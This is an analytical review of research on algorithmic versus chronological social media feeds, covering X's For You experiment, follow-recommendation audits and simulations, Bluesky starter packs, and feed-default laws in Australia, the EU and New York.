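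### From recommended posts to new follows

After the second survey, Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to For You were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for all of that increase. The researchers found no clear change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. Switching the algorithm off didn't change whom people followed.

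The researchers then checked whether these new follows changed the Following feed itself. The extension had recorded that feed for everyone who ran it, including people using For You. The algorithm can't insert posts into a chronological Following feed, so a difference between randomly assigned groups should come from whom they follow. Among people who had spent seven weeks on For You, the share of Following feed posts that came from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the other group. This was a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% of posts to 24%. Before the experiment, the two groups' Following feeds had not differed in this way.

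The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the estimate is based on about 150 people. Even an increase of 2.6 points would be substantial over seven weeks.

These follows could explain why the two switches had such different effects. Suppose Ben has always used the chronological feed and now tries For You. It shows him a conservative activist whom none of his contacts repost, and he follows her. Her posts now appear in his chronological feed too. Dana, who has used For You for years, followed the same activist long ago. When Dana switches to the chronological feed, she loses posts from accounts she doesn't follow but keeps the activist's, so switching removes much less than For You added.

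The survey answers fit this explanation. People who switched to For You gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along (40.9% and 41.0% had a negative view of Zelensky, for example). Only people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

### Would the effect survive switching back?

The experiment didn't directly test whether the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, although Nature Asia says in its press release that they do. No participant switched the algorithm on, switched it off again and then answered a third survey. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study with people who had not.

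Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these groups may differ in ways they didn't measure. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, and more of them were white, had a degree and used X for serious news. The results changed little after adjustment for such differences. But choosing that feed takes some effort, and people who do so may want more control over what they read, or may react differently to unfamiliar posts. If For You users were always harder to influence, the algorithm would have had no earlier effect on them that switching it off could undo.

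Random assignment still makes the results for each group reliable for the people in that group, so the algorithm did change the views of those who had been using the chronological feed. It is uncertain why the views of those who had been using the algorithmic feed didn't change back. The results for the Following feed favour the researchers' explanation, since a follow lasts until the user removes it, but they don't show that the change in attitudes lasts as long.

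A better test would give new users one feed or the other from their first day, then swap the feeds and keep surveying them. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm affects newcomers.

The Meta experiments switched the algorithm off for people who already had it. If the explanation is right, the algorithm may already have influenced whom those people followed, and the finding of no effect on attitudes doesn't rule this out. The influence was probably weaker on Facebook, though, because its Feed in 2020 showed people fewer strangers to follow than For You does.

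The shift to the right may be specific to X in 2023. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which was more conservative in this case, and that it could favour other views elsewhere. The number of likes on recommended posts is consistent with his explanation. But the experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it can't show whether the algorithm promoted conservative content because it was engaging or because X deliberately favoured one side.

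### Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow

Platforms also recommend accounts directly, as in Twitter's "Who to Follow" box. These suggestions influence whom people follow even if they never open a recommendation feed.

Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" box in 2010. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research which found that everyone gained followers from the box, but accounts that were already popular gained more. Their own study used 20 automated accounts from the 2022 midterm elections, whose feeds they later compared. Half of the accounts built their networks from Twitter's suggestions and half from retweets. Each stopped adding accounts once it followed as many as a typical real follower of the Senate candidate it had started with.

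The researchers compared the results with the accounts that 928 real followers of these candidates followed. They classed an account as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its retweets about the election were from influential accounts on that side, and as neutral otherwise.

| Starting candidate and source of follows | Followed accounts on the candidate's side | E–I index | Typical follower count of followed accounts |
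|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, Twitter's suggestions | 40.5% | 0.31 | 396,000 |
| Democrat, retweeted accounts | 51.2% | −0.02 | 22,000 |
| Democrat, real users' choices | 46.7% | 0.07 | 421,000 |
| Republican, Twitter's suggestions | 19.6% | 0.61 | 232,000 |
| Republican, retweeted accounts | 78.9% | −0.58 | 29,000 |
| Republican, real users' choices | 42.5% | 0.15 | 252,000 |

Twitter's suggestions produced less one-sided networks than retweets did, particularly for accounts that started by following a Republican. Two of those accounts ended up following more left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones. People using a following feed discover strangers mainly through retweets, so this is evidence that such a feed can narrow people's networks more than an algorithm does.

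The E–I index makes the suggested networks look more politically mixed than they were. The published percentages imply that it counts ties to neutral accounts as ties across party lines. A score of 0.61 therefore means that about four in five followed accounts were not right-leaning, and many of those accounts may never have posted about politics. Some of the improvement in the score came from ties to neutral accounts rather than to accounts with opposing views.

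Twitter's suggestions spread attention less evenly, leading to accounts with 8 to 18 times as many followers as the retweeted ones. Real users followed accounts about as large as those Twitter suggested, perhaps because they had accepted such suggestions, or because people look for famous accounts anyway.

The suggested accounts also followed one another more, with 18–19% of the possible follow ties present in their networks, compared with 7–13% in the networks built from retweets. Duskin and colleagues point out that researchers often take such density as a sign of an echo chamber, but here the denser networks were less politically uniform.

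The audit has only four or five complete accounts in each group, and a few early suggestions could have led one of them to build an unusual network. The accounts also accepted every suggestion, whereas a real conservative might follow only the three conservatives in a list of ten, building a one-sided network from varied suggestions. This may partly explain why the results seem to conflict with the later experiment on For You, in which people chose whom to follow and added conservative activists. Twitter also changed owners during the audit, in October 2022, and has since changed much of its system.

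### Simulations of repeated suggestions

Audits last weeks, while people build their networks over years. Researchers have used simulations to explore what happens when a platform repeatedly suggests accounts to follow.

Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, started from a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, all friends of friends, and accepted or rejected them. The recommenders took the new ties into account in the next round. After a few rounds, some recommenders directed most of their suggestions to a small group of "super-star" accounts.

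Friend-of-a-friend recommendations concentrate attention partly because accounts with more followers are suggested to more people. If each of an account's followers has 20 followers, an account with 1,000 followers is a friend of a friend to as many as 20,000 people, and an account with ten followers to at most 200. The larger account has a hundred times as many chances to be suggested, and each new follower gives it more. In the simulation, attention became more concentrated whether or not users preferred their own group.

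That preference did affect which group gained exposure. A minority whose members mostly connected with one another received more than its share, while one whose members mostly connected with the majority received less.

Fabbri and colleagues probably overstate the recommender's effect on whom people follow. The users in their simulation never unfollow anyone or find accounts by themselves, so every new tie comes from a suggestion. On average, each user starts with fewer than six ties and then receives 12 suggestions.

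Echo chambers depend more on the starting conditions. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) simulated 400 users who influence one another's opinions. Whenever a user accepts a suggestion, they unfollow a random account they already follow, because people can pay attention to only so many accounts. The paper measured echo chambers by the correlation between a user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts they follow, where 1 is a complete echo chamber.

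Every recommender strengthened echo chambers when users in the same community mostly shared an opinion but had many ties to other communities. When users' opinions had little to do with their community, the recommenders made almost no difference. In networks that were already divided, some recommenders reduced the correlation because they could suggest distant accounts that users would not otherwise have found.

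How people unfollowed made a much bigger difference. With a standard recommender and the conditions that favour echo chambers, suggestions raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.08. When users tended to drop the accounts they disagreed with most, it rose by 0.42 to 0.76. The algorithm supplied the new ties in both cases, but most of the sorting came from users' choices about whom to unfollow.

Both simulations date from 2021, and newer work examines how the kind of suggestion matters. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, use this rule for the chance that a user's next connection is a particular person:

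Chance of connecting = ρ × opinion similarity + (1 − ρ) × similarity of contacts

The first term favours people with similar opinions, and the second favours people with many mutual contacts. The balance between them is set by ρ, which ranges from 0, where only contacts count, to 1, where only opinions do. Another setting controls how strong each preference is. At a strength of 1, someone whose opinion is 0.1 points away is about ten times as likely to appear as someone a full point away. At a strength of 2, they are about a hundred times as likely.

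In a simulation by Dantas Franco and colleagues, users eventually agree when the recommender suggests connections at random. They become divided if it favors either people with similar opinions or people with mutual contacts strongly enough, but a weaker preference is enough in the case of similar opinions. When a recommender strongly favors similar opinions, giving a little weight to mutual contacts keeps the network connected and lets moderate opinions survive. Mutual contacts can link people who disagree, such as two colleagues with a common friend. Because the simulated users are assumed to accept every suggestion and replace a connection at every step, the results are more useful for comparing recommenders than for predicting how divided a platform will become.

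The timing of recommendations may matter too. In another simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) based the behaviour of 100 users on Mastodon data and turned on a content recommender at either the 10th or the 40th step. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, but it mainly concludes that starting later made the network about 10% less clustered and the content 9% more varied. With 5,000 users, the difference in clustering fell to 6%. The users differ in their interests rather than their politics, so this is only indirect evidence about echo chambers, but it suggests that ties formed before recommendations begin can continue to influence the network afterwards.

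None of these simulations compares algorithmic suggestions with the accounts people would find through reposts. The Twitter audit made that comparison, and the algorithm performed better on political variety but worse on follower counts.

### Recommendations by other users

A platform can influence whom people follow without using an algorithm. In June 2024, Bluesky introduced starter packs, lists of accounts and feeds that any user can create and share, so that a newcomer can follow them all at once. At their peak, these packs produced up to 43% of daily follows on the platform, according to research summarized in *Who Belongs Together?* (2026).

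Accounts listed in Bluesky's starter packs, which are user-made lists of accounts to follow, gained followers and then became more active. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) examined about 335,000 packs and found that the benefits went mostly to the listed accounts and might reinforce the advantage of accounts that were already popular. Although Bluesky's Following feed is chronological, some of the inequality in it may therefore come from recommendations by other users.

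## What a following feed by default would change

Most large platforms already offer a following feed, but few open on it. X, for example, opens on For You. Lawmakers now favor two requirements that allow quite different feeds. Some want users to choose which feed opens first, while others want platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on personal data.

### What the laws allow

Australia has gone furthest. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users can choose personalized recommendations or a feed of posts from the friends and creators they follow,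 which they would then see each time they open the app (GeekRadar, 2026, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*).

No app has to change yet. The law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. In late November the government was still consulting on those rules, and it has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law.

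The followed-accounts option limits which posts a feed can show but not how it orders them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the plan as a switch to "chronological defaults", which goes further than the government's description. A platform could apparently rank followed accounts' posts by engagement and still comply. This matters because attention was far more unequal in the simulation by Morini and colleagues when feeds that favoured followed accounts ranked posts by popularity instead of time. The rules will also have to specify whether a post from an account the user doesn't follow counts as in-network when a followed account reposts it.

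The European Union regulates the use of personal data instead. As Pisani and colleagues note, its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer users a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. European law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A platform can therefore comply without offering a following feed. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turned off personalization would see videos popular where they lived and around the world. Such a feed can't put Ana in a filter bubble of her own, because her neighbours see much the same videos. But it resembles the platform-wide popularity ranking that concentrated attention most in the simulation.

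The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend that platforms give more weight to what children say they want than to what they do on the platform. A feed that works this way can also show posts from strangers.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The act defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or their device. It exempts posts from accounts the user follows, provided the platform doesn't use other information about the user to select or rank them. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules. California passed a law with a similar definition of "addictive feed" the same year.

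On a plain reading, the three approaches allow these designs:

| Design | Australia's followed-accounts option | EU option without profiling | New York, minors without a parent's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following feed, newest first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked following feed | Apparently | If the ranking uses no profile | If the ranking uses no other data about the user |
| Mixed feed | No | If the selection and ranking use no profile | If strangers' posts are chosen without data about the user |
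| Pure recommendation feed | No | If the selection and ranking use no profile | If posts are chosen without data about the user |

Only the Australian option excludes strangers' posts, and only for people who choose it. It may also reach more people than the EU's option. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* reports that European platforms don't have to mention the option, whereas the Australian draft required recurring prompts.

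### Likely effects on attention and opinion

The Australian government's case for the choice is mainly about well-being. Communications Minister Anika Wells said that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being", according to Social Media Today's *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (2026). The law could improve well-being by getting people to scroll less and still not reduce echo chambers or concentrated attention.

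A newest-first default would probably spread attention somewhat more evenly. Chronological feeds on Twitter showed posts from more accounts than algorithmic ones did, and early likes don't move a post up a newest-first feed. But accounts with many followers would keep their advantage, and an author with ten followers would find it harder to reach strangers, since only reposts would show their posts to anyone else.

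People with established accounts would probably see about the same range of opinion, because they would keep the follows they had made through recommendations. Some might see fewer posts from opponents, as Milli and colleagues' participants did in their chronological feeds. The change could affect new users more, in either direction, because they would build their networks without a recommendation feed. They could still get suggestions of whom to follow, but on Twitter those suggestions led mostly to large accounts.

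An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* welcomes a clear choice, since platforms have often buried such controls deep in their settings, but is uncertain whether an on–off switch would reduce filter bubbles. Another academic, in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, objects that a platform can keep profiling people who have turned recommendations off. That academic would make the safer setting the default and also limit what recommendation systems may optimize for. Unlike a switch, such a limit would affect people who keep the recommendation feed.

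### The platforms' objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September that "the average user experience gets much worse" with a chronological feed. He said such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers", which drown out creators and, even more, the user's friends. He added that people miss more content and spend much less time on the platform, according to 9to5Google's *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (2026). The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (2026) reports that he also said engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply.

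His point about brands is correct as arithmetic. Suppose Ana follows 40 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day. Her friends write 40 posts a week and the brands write 140, so 78% of the posts in a newest-first feed come from brands. The attention an account gets in such a feed depends on how often it posts as well as how many followers it has.

The Next Web replies that Instagram created this problem because its ranked feed led professional accounts to post often. That may be part of the explanation, but a newest-first feed also rewards frequent posting, and does so more directly. A simpler solution is to limit how many posts one account can place in a feed. If the limit were one per day, Ana would see up to 40 posts a week from friends and 35 from brands. The Australian option seems to allow such a limit, since it doesn't require a particular order.

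The fall in engagement is plausible, although Mosseri's upper limit of 50% is large. In Meta's 2020 experiment, people with a newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than people with the standard feed, but time and engagement are different measures. The Next Web observes that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform. A drop in use is therefore an argument against the law only for people who think the lost time was well spent.

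The more serious objection is that people would be less satisfied with a following feed, which would be bad for them as well as for Meta. This is hard to check because the satisfaction scores are Meta's own. Evidence from Twitter suggests the opposite, at least for politics. Milli and colleagues found that participants wanted the political tweets in the algorithmic feed less than those in the chronological one.

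### What users say they prefer

Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26% in a 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%.

Hutchinson writes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always declines when they get one. Both can be true if people prefer such a feed because it lets them finish reading and put the phone down.

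The feed people say they prefer is also often not the one they use. Only 24% of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were using the chronological feed. They were a different group from YouGov's respondents, but the default probably explains some of the gap, since users had to switch out of For You themselves. A notice that asks people to choose would give a better idea of what they want. How many people end up with a following feed will then depend largely on which feed the rules assign to those who dismiss the notice without answering.

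If mostly light users choose the following feed, the people who stay with recommendations will account for an even larger share of viewing time than of users. Politicians and creators would therefore still have good reason to write for the algorithm, and their posts would appear in following feeds too. A partial switch might still reduce segregation. In the Exposure–Engagement model of Pisani and colleagues, segregation usually fell even when only a tenth of users switched, but the model assumed that the supply of posts would not change.

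### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

Platforms could also keep recommending strangers' posts but choose them differently. Besides the chronological version, Larooij and Törnberg tested five changes to their simulated platform. Three changed how it ranked posts from accounts the agents didn't follow, and the other two hid information from the agents. The table gives averages over five runs.

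| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Average followers | Reposts of the most-reposted post | Separation between parties | Inequality of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 6.9 | 243 | E–I index of −0.84 | Gini of 0.83 for followers, 0.94 for reposts |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | 132 | 7.4 | 121 | No measurable change | Lower |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 6.9 | 181 | Little change | Little change |
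| Favour empathy and reasoning | 168 | 5.9 | 180 | E–I index of −0.74 | Slightly higher |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 8.4 | 169 | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 6.1 | 200 | Little change | Slightly higher |

Favouring posts with fewer reposts addresses only the concentration of attention. It halved the reposts of the top post and cut the largest following by about a third, although the chronological version reduced concentration much more. The agents followed their own party as strongly as before.

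To counter echo chambers, the simulated platform gave more promotion to posts whose writers differed more from the reader politically. This solved only part of the problem, because agents saw more posts from the other side but still engaged mainly with their own. Real people may not react much better. Seeing more from the other side didn't measurably change attitudes in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, and Milli and colleagues' participants felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by the algorithm.

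The fourth row shows a version of a bridging algorithm, which promotes posts that might connect people who disagree. Larooij and Törnberg used software that scores the text of each post for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. The algorithm had the largest effect on echo chambers of any change, raising the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%. But one of the five runs of the unaltered platform also scored −0.74, so this gain is within the range that chance produced. The algorithm was also the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention.

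Bridging made attention slightly more unequal because a small set of high-scoring posts filled many of the places in the feed. The agents also followed fewer accounts, 5.9 each on average instead of 6.9. The most-followed user lost followers but still had about 29 times the average.

Larooij and Törnberg call these results upper bounds because they applied each change more strongly than a commercial platform plausibly would. It is doubtful that the results are upper bounds for echo chambers. The three ranking changes affected only the half of the timeline that came from strangers. Language models also tend to overstate how strongly people prefer their own party, so real users might respond more.

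### Posts that both sides like

Another form of bridging uses readers' likes instead of software to identify the posts. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) ranked each post by how many likes it got from the party opposing its author's. Suppose one Republican's post gets 200 likes from Republicans and five from Democrats, while another gets 40 and 30. The first post ranks higher by total likes, 205 to 70, but the second ranks higher under the bridging rule, which counts only the Democrats' likes.

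The simulation had 500 agents run by GPT-3.5, with personas based on Americans who used Twitter in 2020. Each agent followed 30 others, and the simulation was designed to make agents more likely to follow those with similar politics. The agents shared news stories from 1 July 2020, then liked and commented on one another's posts. Törnberg and colleagues ran the same agents with three feeds and measured how toxic the posts were and how often likes and comments crossed party lines.

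| Feed | Toxicity score | E–I index, comments | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, most liked and commented first | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| All users, most liked and commented first | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| All users, most liked by the opposing party first | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

In the following feed, about 5 or 6 comments in 100 went to someone from the other party. Opening the feed to everyone raised that to 15, but toxicity also rose by nearly 50%, because agents replied angrily to posts that upset them and their replies pushed those posts up the ranking. Milli and colleagues similarly found that the algorithmic feed on the real Twitter showed users more posts from opponents and more anger. With the bridging feed, two-thirds of comments crossed party lines, and toxicity was the lowest of the three feeds.

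The gap between the first two feeds exists partly because the researchers started the agents with one-sided networks. The first feed also ranks posts from followed accounts, so the simulation doesn't show how a newest-first following feed would perform. The bridging feed's score for likes is not very surprising, because its rule selects posts that opponents already like. The comments are better evidence because the rule ignores them. But GPT-3.5 writes more politely than people do, and one simulated day is too short for anyone to learn how to exploit the ranking.

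This form of bridging addresses the echo chamber charge more directly than a following feed does, because it puts both parties' posts in the same feed and makes insults unlikely to spread. It may still leave out much of what the parties disagree about. The simulated feed favoured topics that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music. A careful argument for a stricter abortion law could get few likes from Democrats and rank low, even if it would be useful for them to read.

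Törnberg and colleagues didn't measure attention concentration, but the rule may well make it worse. It gives every user the same ranking of the whole platform, as ranking by popularity does, so the few posts at the top would fill everyone's feed. A platform could reduce this by applying the bridging score to a different pool of posts for each user, such as those by friends of friends.

### Feeds that users build

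On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed with its own rules and offer it to others. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) describes research on the effects of giving users this control.

User-built feeds let users, rather than the platform, choose the pool of posts and how it is ranked, but whether that helps with either charge depends on what people build. A feed of every post that mentions a town, newest first, would include residents of all parties, and their follower counts would not affect the ranking. A feed of posts by progressive academics would mostly show one side's opinions, and its maker could rank it by likes. People who choose accounts that share their politics may well choose feeds the same way.

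Evidence from Bluesky gives little reason to expect attention to be spread more evenly. A few custom feeds have far more subscribers than the rest, which gives their makers great influence over whose posts people see. Custom feeds also tend to favour authors they have featured before, so the advantage goes to authors who arrived first instead of those with large followings.
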